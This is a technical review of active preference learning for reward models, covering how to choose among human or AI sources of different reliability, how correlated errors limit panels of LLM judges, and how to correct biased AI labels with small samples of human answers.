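Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned the value of information into a rule for choosing a source. They left out costs and measured value by how accurate the learner's belief about the reward becomes. The belief is a probability distribution over possible reward weights, which determine how much each feature of an item matters.

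For each question, the learner does the following:

1. Draw two items at random.
2. For every source, use the current belief to predict how likely each answer is.
3. Work out the belief that would follow from each answer, and its average error.
4. Ask the source with the lowest expected error.

In symbols, the learner picks the reliability

β* = argmin_β E[ M(P(w | y, β), w) ]

where w is a set of reward weights drawn from the current belief, y is the answer that a source with reliability β would give, and M measures how far the updated belief is from w. If M is the squared error, the rule picks the source whose answer should leave the belief with the smallest variance.

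### Why the most accurate source is not always the best

Suppose the learner knows that one item is better than another, but not whether the gap is 2 or 4. A source with β = 50 picks the better item virtually every time in both cases, so the learner can't use its answers to estimate the gap. A source with β = 0.5 is right 73% of the time if the gap is 2 and 88% of the time if it is 4. In 100 independent answers it would make about 27 mistakes in the first case and 12 in the second, so the learner could tell the two cases apart about 97% of the time.

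One answer from the noisy source helps only a little. If both gaps are equally likely, the variance of the learner's belief falls from 1 to 0.96 on average, while an answer from the accurate source leaves it at 1.

The accurate source is far more useful when the learner doesn't know which item is better. If the gap is equally likely to be +2 or −2, its variance is 4. One answer from the source with β = 50 reduces the variance to almost zero, while one from the source with β = 0.5 reduces it only to 3.1. A sensible learner therefore asks accurate sources first, to establish the order, and noisier ones later, to measure the gaps.

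Barnett and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulation of restaurant recommendations. The learner had to learn how much a user cares about cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It could choose among 21 simulated sources with reliabilities evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and it asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. The reliability of the most informative source was high at first and fell as the learner became more confident. The one-step rule learned the user's weights more accurately than choosing sources at random, always asking the source with reliability β = 1, or always asking the most reliable source.

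The advantage of noisy sources depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. A source whose mistakes come from inattention might instead be right 75% of the time whether the gap is 2 or 4. A learner that assumed β = 0.5 for this source would estimate a gap of about 2.2 in both cases. The rule also requires the learner to know every source's reliability in advance.

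If a project only needs to rank outcomes, questions about how much better one is than another are wasted. The size of the difference matters when an action's outcome is uncertain, because the learner then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

### The hidden utility bandit

The one-step rule assumes that the learner only has to learn. Freedman and colleagues study a learner that also has to act, in a model they call the hidden utility bandit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, without knowing what they are worth. The learner ordinarily sees the reward after each choice, but in this version the reward stays hidden and only the sources can judge it.

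The model has three parts:

- Items, each with a fixed reward that the learner can't see.
- Arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities.
- Sources, each with a known reliability β and a known price.

At each step the learner either pulls an arm or asks a source. If it pulls an arm, it sees the resulting item and receives that item's reward, but doesn't observe the reward. If it asks a source, it pays for the query and gets a comparison of two randomly drawn items. The learner aims to maximise total reward minus query costs, with later rewards counting for less. In the main comparison of ways to choose sources, each step of delay reduced a reward's value by 1%, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its full value.

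In the paper's main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student. Papers on applications are worth 8 points to the student, papers on benchmarks 5, and theory papers 1. At ICLR, 80% of the papers are on applications and the rest are theory, which averages 6.6 points. At ICML, 20% are on applications and 80% on benchmarks, which averages 5.6. If applications were worth only 6 points, ICLR would average 5.0 and ICML 5.2, and the system should recommend ICML. The student ranks the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so a source that only gives this ranking could not tell the system which conference is better, even if it were perfectly accurate.

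### Planning by simulating the future

Freedman and colleagues' solution, Active Teacher Selection (ATS), keeps a probability distribution over both the items' rewards and what each arm produces. After each answer, ATS multiplies the probability of each possible set of rewards by the probability of that answer given those rewards. It updates the probabilities for an arm in the same way whenever that arm produces an item.

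ATS chooses its next action by simulation:

1. Draw a possible world from the belief, with definite rewards and arm probabilities.
2. Simulate a sequence of actions in that world, generating the items and answers that it would produce.
3. At the end of the sequence, estimate the remaining reward by assuming that the learner keeps pulling the arm that then looks best.
4. Repeat this many times and take the first action with the highest average total.

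Because ATS simulates several steps ahead, it can identify a series of cheap answers that may be worth buying even if the first answer alone would change nothing. The one-step rule can miss such a series when the learner judges an answer by the decision it leads to, as in the chatbot example.

With enough simulations per step, the chosen action converges to the best one for the learner's current belief, but Freedman and colleagues give no bound on how many simulations that takes. The method also works only on problems small enough for the learner to keep a belief over a grid of possible rewards, which rules out the neural reward models that chatbots use.

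### Does choosing the source help?

The conference experiment used three simulated professors as sources, with reliabilities of 0, 0.01 and 50. Asking them carried no direct penalty, but the system could not make a recommendation on a day it spent asking. Freedman and colleagues created 20 versions of the problem and ran each method 25 times on each version, for 1,000 steps per run.

They compared ATS with learners on a fixed schedule, which is closer to how most chatbot developers work. These learners spent the first 50, 100 or 200 steps asking professors and recommending conferences at random, then estimated the rewards once and from then on recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the most discounted reward and learned the most accurate values for the papers. It asked fewer questions than the fixed-schedule learners at the start, but kept asking occasionally throughout the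 run.

The fixed-schedule learners estimated the rewards from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01, who is right only 52% of the time even on a gap of 7 points. The comparison therefore combines the benefits of flexible timing and a better source.

A second comparison isolates the effect of choosing the source. One version of ATS chose which professor to ask, while the other chose only when to ask and got a professor at random. The version that chose the professor consistently earned more. The other pulled all the arms about equally often and typically failed to find the best conference.

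Most of that gain probably came from avoiding the two professors whose answers were nearly random, so the experiment is good evidence for avoiding useless sources but not for seeking out noisy ones. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, because how often he makes mistakes depends on the size of the gap. But a learner would need about 66,000 of his answers to tell a gap of 3 from a gap of 1 with 90% confidence.

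In another test, the professors charged for their answers. As prices rose, ATS asked less often, took longer to find the best conference, and performed slightly worse overall.

### A trial that never tests

Freedman and colleagues also applied ATS to sources that are not people. In a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines, the arms were vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, and the sources were three ways of checking for infection.

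| Test | Real price | Reliability β |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | $1.20 | 0.36 |
| Antigen test | $42 | 1.32 |
| RT-PCR test | $62 | 2.54 |

Patients' outcomes averaged 7.5 points with vaccine A, 5.75 with vaccine B and 5 with no vaccine. ATS identified vaccine A as the best and used few expensive tests. The fixed-schedule learners also identified it but ran too many tests.

A policy that assigned patients to vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than ATS. It learned nothing about the vaccines, so at the end of the trial it still gave patients the best one only a third of the time.

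Freedman and colleagues suggest that the policy scored higher because it avoided the points lost to testing. Each test took away at most 0.31 points in the simulation, but it also used up a step that could have gone to a patient, worth at least 5 points. Discounting adds to the effect by giving the most weight to early steps, when ATS was still learning. The score also leaves out everyone who would receive a vaccine after the trial, although they are the main reason for running a trial. How much a learner should ask depends on how long it will use the answers, and it will ask too little if its designer sets that period too short.

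### Estimating reliability before choosing

ATS takes the sources' reliabilities as given. To estimate them, Freedman and colleagues have all the sources judge the same pair of items repeatedly. If a source picks the worse item with probability P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × gap

A source that picks the better item 73% of the time scores 1, and one that does so 88% of the time scores 2, so the second is twice as reliable even if the gap between the items is unknown. In 100 simulations with true reliabilities of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to tell those two sources apart, but not to rank several similar ones.

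The procedure requires a trusted answer about which of the two items is better. Because the model doesn't allow negative β, it cannot represent a source that picks the worse item 88% of the time, which would have a β of −2. If the learner assigned such a source a positive β, it would become more confident in the wrong reward with every answer it received.

Freedman and colleagues also give an upper and a lower bound on the number of questions needed to learn the rewards. Both depend on p, the accuracy of the least reliable source on the closest pair of items. If one source answers at random, p is 50% however good the others are, so we can learn little from the bounds about a learner that can avoid that source. The upper bound also seems to count wrong answers instead of questions. For example, it gives a maximum of about two questions to get 20 correct answers, with 95% confidence, from a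 source that is right 90% of the time.

### Choosing the question and the source together

Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. both draw the questions at random. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes two ways for a learner to choose both the question and the source. It can pick a question first and then rank the sources for it, or it can score every pairing of a question with a source. A common score multiplies the usefulness of the question by the performance of the source. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that the learner now also has to decide whether to ask a person or a language model, and which one.

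The best source depends on the question, and multiplying two separate scores doesn't account for this. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive a joint score from the statistics of the preference model. They assume a reply's reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in RCDB. They also give each source a separate reliability for each topic, so a lawyer can be reliable on legal questions and unreliable on musical ones.

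Let θ be the unknown weights, z the difference between the features of the two replies, and β the reliability of the source on that topic. The learner keeps an information matrix, which adds up what the past answers reveal about the weights:

H = sum of σ′(β θ·z) β² z zᵀ over past answers

Here σ′ is the slope of σ, which is largest when the answer is hardest to predict. The matrix H determines a confidence region, an ellipsoid around the current estimate that probably contains the true weights. The ellipsoid's volume shrinks as the determinant of H grows. A set of questions that maximises the determinant is called D-optimal.

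The learner doesn't know θ, so it uses its latest estimate. It considers every available pairing of a question and a source, asks the one that would increase the determinant most, and updates the estimate after each answer. A standard identity in matrix algebra saves it from computing a new determinant for each pairing. It only has to find the pairing with the largest value of

σ′(β × gap) β² × zᵀH⁻¹z

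where the gap is the estimated difference in reward between the two replies. The factor zᵀH⁻¹z plays the same role as the squared uncertainty u² in RCDB, so it is large for comparisons unlike any that the learner has already asked about.

The rest of the formula measures how well the source suits the question.

| Reliability β | Right on a gap of 0.5 | Information, gap of 0.5 | Right on a gap of 2 | Information, gap of 2 |
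|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.06 | 73% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 88% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 | 98% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 88% | 1.68 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

The most reliable source is also the most informative for the close pair, but for the clear pair the source with β = 1 is about 20 times as informative as the one with β = 4. For any comparison, a source is most informative when β times the gap is about 2.4, at which point it is right about 92% of the time. Barnett and colleagues found by calculation that the most reliable source is not necessarily the most informative, and Liu and colleagues later proved it.

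### What the guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues prove that their rule is asymptotically D-optimal. This means that, as the number of answers grows without limit, no other rule for choosing from the same questions and sources gives a confidence region with a smaller volume. This includes rules that choose only the questions or only the sources.

The final policy picks replies by a cautious estimate of their reward. With T answers and d features, its shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of √(d/T), ignoring logarithms, so four times as many answers halve the bound. Random questions can achieve the same rate if they cover the features well. In that case, choosing questions carefully reduces the error but doesn't make it shrink faster as answers accumulate.

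Both results require known reliabilities and fixed features. For a reward model that learns its own features, the formula becomes a local approximation. In a later survey, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

### How much joint choice gained

In the main simulation, the learner chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 10,000. It had to learn five weights from 20 sources with reliabilities between 0 and 2.

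| What the learner chose | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Question and source | 1.25 |
| Question only | 1.48 |
| Source only | 2.16 |
| Neither | 3.30 |

These figures give the accuracy reached with a fixed number of answers, not the number of answers saved. If the error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, a learner that chose at random would need about seven times as many to match the best result. This estimate is rough because all the errors are large. The true weights have a total length of 1.12, so guessing zero for every weight would have been slightly more accurate than even the best estimate.

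The comparison also lacks a learner that always asks the most reliable source, which Barnett and colleagues included. Most gaps in this simulation are well below 1, where the most reliable source is usually also the most informative, so that learner might have done almost as well.

Liu and colleagues then tested the method on PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of language models. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then used existing preference data to estimate how reliable each group was on each topic. The learner could use up to 5,000 answers, not counting the data used to estimate reliability. PRISM is a finished dataset, so the test did not assign new questions to anyone.

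Liu and colleagues fix the scale of the estimates by setting every group's reliability on the first topic to 1. This also fixes the sign of the reward, but it assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic and that none reverses its answers.

The researchers used each trained reward model to pick the best of two to four replies to a question and checked how highly people had rated the chosen reply on a 100-point scale. The learner sent its queries in batches of 50 or 100.

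| Method | Average rating, batches of 50 | Average rating, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and source | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Source only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Linear approximation | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Question only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |

APO, an earlier method, chooses questions by uncertainty. The linear approximation leaves the slope σ′ out of the information matrix. Both methods choose the source at random.

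Joint choice did best, but it beat random choice by only 1.0 points at one batch size and 0.5 at the other. Liu and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant. However, random choice's own score differed by 0.6 points between the two batch sizes, even though batch size doesn't affect how it chooses, so the 0.5-point gain is weak evidence that joint choice is better.

Choosing only the questions did worse than choosing at random in both columns. With batches of 100, it also did worse than random choice on all nine parts of a separate reward-model benchmark, while joint choice beat random choice on eight. Choosing only the questions may have done poorly because the learner doesn't update its estimate until a batch is complete, so a batch of the highest-scoring questions may contain many near-duplicates.

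### Active against random questions in language models

Other recent work on language models mostly chooses questions for a single judge, so it tests only half of the joint problem. The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 9 billion parameters. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match standard training on 200,000. They extrapolate that with a million comparisons it would match standard training on a billion.

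Choosing which questions to ask accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The standard method collects all its comparisons on the original model's replies, then trains the reward model and finally the chatbot. The new method updates both after every batch of 64 comparisons, so it always asks about the current chatbot's replies. It also changes the training rule slightly to stop performance from collapsing partway through. Finally, it adds a model of its own uncertainty to guide the choice of replies to compare. The fair test of active choice is against a version that updates just as often but picks two of 16 replies at random, and the tenfold figure doesn't come from that test.

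The answers in that experiment came from a larger reward model that Google had trained on human feedback. Its answers followed the Bradley–Terry equation exactly, with one fixed reliability, so the saving could be smaller with people.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also reports consistent gains over earlier active methods in reward model accuracy and in picking the best of several replies. Its guarantee on the number of answers needed adapts to the difficulty of the particular problem, which the paper describes as a first for this kind of learning.

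By contrast, Oh and colleagues found that actively choosing comparisons gave no consistent benefit over random pairs. They argue that a modern language model has already learned most of what it needs, and that its own replies are varied enough for it to learn the rest from random pairs. Better judges didn't change the result. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, random pairs consistently produced higher win rates, though actively choosing pairs better preserved the models' general abilities.

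Active choice prevented severe collapses in one small model, which has 2 billion parameters. When this model trained on random pairs with one judge, it lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs was 15.9 points, because a few runs collapsed while others were fine. With active choice, the average change was close to zero and the runs hardly differed. The two stronger small models showed much smaller differences.

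Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which favours pairs with a large estimated gap in reward. A rule based on the information matrix would tend to avoid such pairs unless the two replies also differed in ways the learner had rarely seen. It might therefore have chosen quite different pairs, so the negative result doesn't rule out that it would help.

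## Combining AI judgments with scarce human answers

AI judges are much cheaper and faster than people, so many developers have an AI judge label most comparisons and ask people about only a few. Human answers are most useful on the comparisons the judge gets wrong, but developers have to guess which ones those are.

### Sending people the doubtful comparisons

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the judge's mistakes by checking its labels against each other. Their method works in rounds:

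1. A language model labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each comparison, the learner computes how much higher the reward model scores the labelled winner than the labelled loser, and sorts the comparisons by this gap.
4. The learner keeps labels with large positive gaps and reverses those with strongly negative gaps. People answer the comparisons just above the reversed ones.
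5. A new reward model trains on the human answers and the AI labels with larger gaps, and the cycle repeats.

A small or negative gap means a label fits poorly with the judge's other labels. If the judge usually favours accurate replies but once chose an inaccurate one, the reward model will probably score that reply below the one the judge rejected.

Xu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o as the judge on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, a set of summaries. People labelled about one in four comparisons within a random quarter of each dataset, or 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR overall. On new comparisons, accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR.

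The researchers then relabelled the whole dataset with the final reward model and trained a chatbot on the relabelled data with DPO. The table shows how often another AI judge preferred each chatbot's replies to the replies of the model before DPO.

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random comparisons | 52.5% | 59.8% |
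| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than the full set of human labels, and Xu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner training data. Any biases that the AI judge scoring the chatbots shares with GPT-4o are unlikely to explain RLTHF's advantage, because GPT-4o's labels alone produced the worst results.

In a test on HH-RLHF, adding human answers alone barely helped, raising the result from 75.7% to 75.8%. The full method, which also counted each human answer four times and left out doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7% after five rounds.

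### Asking other models where the judge is wrong

RLTHF can miss mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If the judge always favours longer replies, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the wrong labels get large positive gaps. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the labels with large gaps, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For a set of 50,000 comparisons, that means fewer than 50 checks, which would expose a judge that is usually wrong but could easily miss a bias that affects a few percent of its labels.

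Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, compare the judge with other models instead. Like *Hybrid Preferences*, a 2025 method by Miranda and colleagues, theirs trains on human answers to selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. Let p be the judge's probability that the first reply is better, and let μ be the average probability from three larger models. The score of a comparison is

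s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

This is the squared error to expect from the judge if the larger models are right.

| Judge's probability p | Larger models' average μ | Score s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | any value | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The WAPA method gives a higher score to a high-confidence label that the larger models contradict than to a label the judge gave with low confidence. It then adjusts the scores to account for whose preferences the AI currently predicts badly and whose matter most to the application, and sends the highest-scoring comparisons to people.

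Training on true answers alone gave better average prediction quality than training on AI labels alone. With true answers to 20% of the comparisons, WAPA closed 75% to 86% of that gap, while choosing comparisons by the judge's own uncertainty closed 40% to 49%. But the gap seems to be only a point or two on a 100-point scale, since WAPA's lead over the next best method was at most 0.52 points.

The true answers were synthetic preferences of invented characters, not answers from people. The main comparison also leaves out the simpler option of having the three larger models label everything.

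WAPA gives a low score to any mistake that the larger models share, as the last row of the table shows. Its success therefore depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### Why ten judges that agree may be worth little more than one

Suppose ten AI judges each pick the better reply 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, each vote has a log-odds weight of 1.39, and ten votes for the same reply add up to 13.9, or odds of about a million to one.

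Now suppose that on 40% of comparisons all ten judges give the same answer because they learned the same habits from similar training data. This shared answer is right 80% of the time. On the other 60%, their errors are independent. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is now 0.4.

All ten judges are right on 38.4% of comparisons and all ten are wrong on 8.0%, so a unanimous verdict is right only 83% of the time. Its correct weight is 1.57, only slightly more than a single judge's.

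A person who is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the judges', has a weight of 2.20. If this person disagrees with all ten judges, a learner that adds up the votes will put the odds that the judges are right at more than 100,000 to one, but the person is right in 65% of such cases.

### How often current models share mistakes

Real judges' errors also overlap, though less neatly than in this example. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

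Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Ninety such judges would be worth 2.5, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated labels for online shopping, applied the same formula to 21 combinations of models and prompts.

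| Study | Task | Judges | Error correlation | Independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | Which of two chatbot replies is better | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel can still be useful, and in *SynthAVE* it did better than any of its members. But on the chatbot replies in Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was right 92.7% of the time, and the best single judge was right 95.5%. A project would need trusted answers to find out which judge is best, but doing so may help more than adding a tenth judge.

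Estimating each judge's reliability does not solve the problem. Dawid and Skene's method for doing this assumes that judges' errors are independent, and it lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one of Kohli's sentence datasets. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. People's errors are also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten human answers to the same questions are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

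Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, but the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's study were all from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not help much. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim at the rate

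p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two judges accepts 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Replacing one judge with another that accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured a similar drop in correlation when they paired models from different families, using verdicts read from the models' internal activations. In their tests, the rate of shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations and rose slightly with another.

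Using more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

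Agreement among judges is still some evidence that a label is right. In a small test in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), AI labels matched the human consensus 77.4% of the time when three judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they split two to one. A project can therefore use unanimity to help decide which labels to check first, but not to replace human answers.

### Correcting a biased judge with a random sample

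A project can measure a judge's bias by having people answer a random sample of the comparisons. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses such a sample to correct an estimate based on many AI labels:

corrected estimate = average AI label + average of (human answer − AI label) in the sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new chatbot to the old one. An AI judge picks the new chatbot in 64% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the judge then both evaluate a separate random sample of 400 comparisons, where the judge picks the new chatbot 65% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. The judge's rate in the sample is 10 points too high, so subtracting 10 points from 64% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

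However biased the judge is, the corrected estimate equals, on average, the figure that people would have given if they had answered every comparison. With a reasonably large sample, a 95% confidence interval contains that figure about 95% of the time. This holds for a worse judge too, but the interval is wider.

Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 14% of the sample. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the 400 human answers alone. Without the judge, a standard error of 1.9 points would require about 710 human answers. The judge's average has a standard error of only 0.5 points, but it is 10 points too high.

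*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) notes that the gain depends on how closely the AI labels track the human ones. A later version of the method, PPI++, gives the AI labels less influence when they are poor. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can reduce the number of human answers needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

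The guarantee assumes that the human answers are right and that the sample represents the comparisons of interest. It also applies only to the average. The developer in the example learns that the judge overrates the new chatbot, but not which of the judge's 10,000 labels are wrong.

### Mistakes that the judge is sure about

People who answer only the comparisons an AI judge is unsure about cannot correct its confident mistakes. Suppose the judge is wrong on 40% of the 2,000 comparisons it is unsure about and 10% of the 8,000 it is confident about. Each group contains 800 mistakes. If people answer all 2,000 unsure cases correctly, the 800 confident mistakes remain, and the human answers contain no evidence of them.

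The judge's stated confidence may be a poor guide to where it is unsure. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) described 500 weighted three-sided dice to one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which predicted how 100 rolls of each die would turn out and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The prediction error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (completely wrong).

| Information about the weighting | Average error | Average confidence |
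|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Which way it leans | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The model was most confident when it had no information. Checking its least confident predictions worked no better than checking predictions chosen at random.

A judge's uncertainty may also come from disagreement among people, which more human answers do not remove. Lail's method estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge's lack of information and sends people the cases where that amount is largest. On sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, this removed 83% more error than sending people the cases with the most total uncertainty. A much simpler rule, asking about the items with the fewest human labels so far, did almost as well.

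Other AI judges may not catch an automated judge's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median score from three language models with 84 confident errors by another kind of automated judge. The median repeated the wrong answer in 73 cases.

A project can have humans check doubtful comparisons more often than others, as long as every comparison has some chance of being checked. It then weights each checked comparison by one divided by that chance. The table applies these weights to the example above, with a 50% chance of a check for unsure cases and 5% for confident ones.

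| Judge's state | Comparisons | People check | Mistakes expected | Weight of each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Confident | 8,000 | 400 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

People answer 1,400 comparisons instead of 2,000, and the project gets an unbiased estimate of the mistakes in both groups. The project still has to use that estimate to correct the labels that nobody checked.

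The estimate becomes unreliable when some labels have a very small chance of being checked. If people checked only one confident label in 1,000, they would see about eight of them and find no mistakes 43% of the time. Each mistake they did find would count as 1,000 mistakes. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) therefore estimates how good the uncertainty scores are and moves towards random sampling when they are poor. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard, which is to choose most comparisons by their predicted error but mix in 10% uniform sampling.

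Most versions of prediction-powered inference also rule out adaptive querying, because they require a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier answers. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to ranking language models when earlier answers influence the choice of the next pair. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice among several AI predictors with different prices, so that one budget covers both the AI labels and the human checks.

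### Training on corrected labels

A developer training a chatbot needs to correct the whole training process, not just one average, and mixing in some human answers does not do this. If an AI judge is wrong 37% of the time and people label a random fifth of the comparisons, about 30% of all the labels are still wrong, and the errors are still biased in the same direction.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

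corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled data − average of (loss with the AI label − loss with the human answer) on the trusted data

If the judge agrees with the human answer, the two losses in the brackets cancel. If the judge is wrong, their difference is the gap between the two replies' scores, so the correction pushes the scores towards the human answer with a constant gradient. With 8,000 AI labels and 2,000 trusted answers, each correction counts four times as much as one AI label, because it stands in for mistakes that nobody has checked.

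The trusted answers often come from an older dataset in which other models wrote the replies. Xia and colleagues therefore weight each trusted comparison by how likely the current model is to produce its two replies, relative to the models that wrote them.

The method, DB-DPO, was tested on summaries, with a judge deliberately biased towards longer ones. The judge agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model's summaries beat reference summaries.

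| Share of trusted labels | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | DB-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels did slightly better than ordinary DPO with 30%. The correction closed only part of the gap to training on trusted labels alone, which reached 81.6%.

In this test, a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, stood in for people, both supplying the trusted labels and judging the results. When a GPT model not used in training judged the results instead, the gains shrank to between 0.4 and 2.2 points, and DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels no longer beat ordinary DPO with 30%. Each method was also trained only once, and a real judge's biases may be harder to correct than the bias the researchers added.

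Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Under their stronger assumptions, the part of the bound due to having few human answers is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people and n is the number of human answers. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling the number of human answers.

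## Sources that answer strategically

A strategic source knows roughly how the learner will use its answers and chooses them to get the result it wants. Reversing every answer is the crudest strategy and the easiest to counter, because the learner can model it with a fixed negative β. Subtler strategies violate the assumptions behind the reliability estimates.

### Good answers that hide a few bad ones

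Most estimation methods assume that a source is equally reliable on every question. Suppose a source answers 980 of 1,000 questions honestly and gets 90% of them right, but reverses its answers on the 20 questions about one company's products. It is right 88.4% of the time overall, so its answers get a weight of 2.03, not much less than the 2.20 of a source that is honest throughout. The correct weight on the 20 reversed questions is −2.20. With a weight of 2.03 each, two such sources would outvote an honest specialist who is right 98% of the time on those questions.

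Liu, Shi and Sun's method, which uses a separate reliability for each topic, would expose this source if the learner happened to treat the company's products as a topic. But the learner has to guess where the source has chosen to lie.

### Groups that act together

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that sources err independently, so it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose five honest sources are each right 70% of the time, and three colluders give the same randomly chosen answer to each question. If the algorithm starts by assuming that everyone is right 70% of the time, its first round raises the colluders' estimated accuracy to 79% and lowers the honest sources' to 63%. The three colluders then outweigh the five honest sources combined, and later rounds move the estimates to 100% and 50%.

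The honest majority here doesn't protect this method. If there are as many colluders as honest sources, and the colluders imitate the honest sources' pattern of errors, the permutation argument applies and no analysis of the answers can distinguish the two groups.

### Honest people who exaggerate

An annotator who likes short replies may expect the others to like long ones, and so pick the short reply every time, even after judging the long one slightly better. This breaks the assumption that people's answers reflect what they want regardless of how the learner will use those answers.

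People can exaggerate a preference over a series of comparisons, though not in a single one. Under Bradley–Terry with β = 1, someone who values brevity at 1 point picks the shorter of two otherwise equal replies 73% of the time. If they pick it 95% of the time instead, the learner infers that brevity is worth about 3 points to them.

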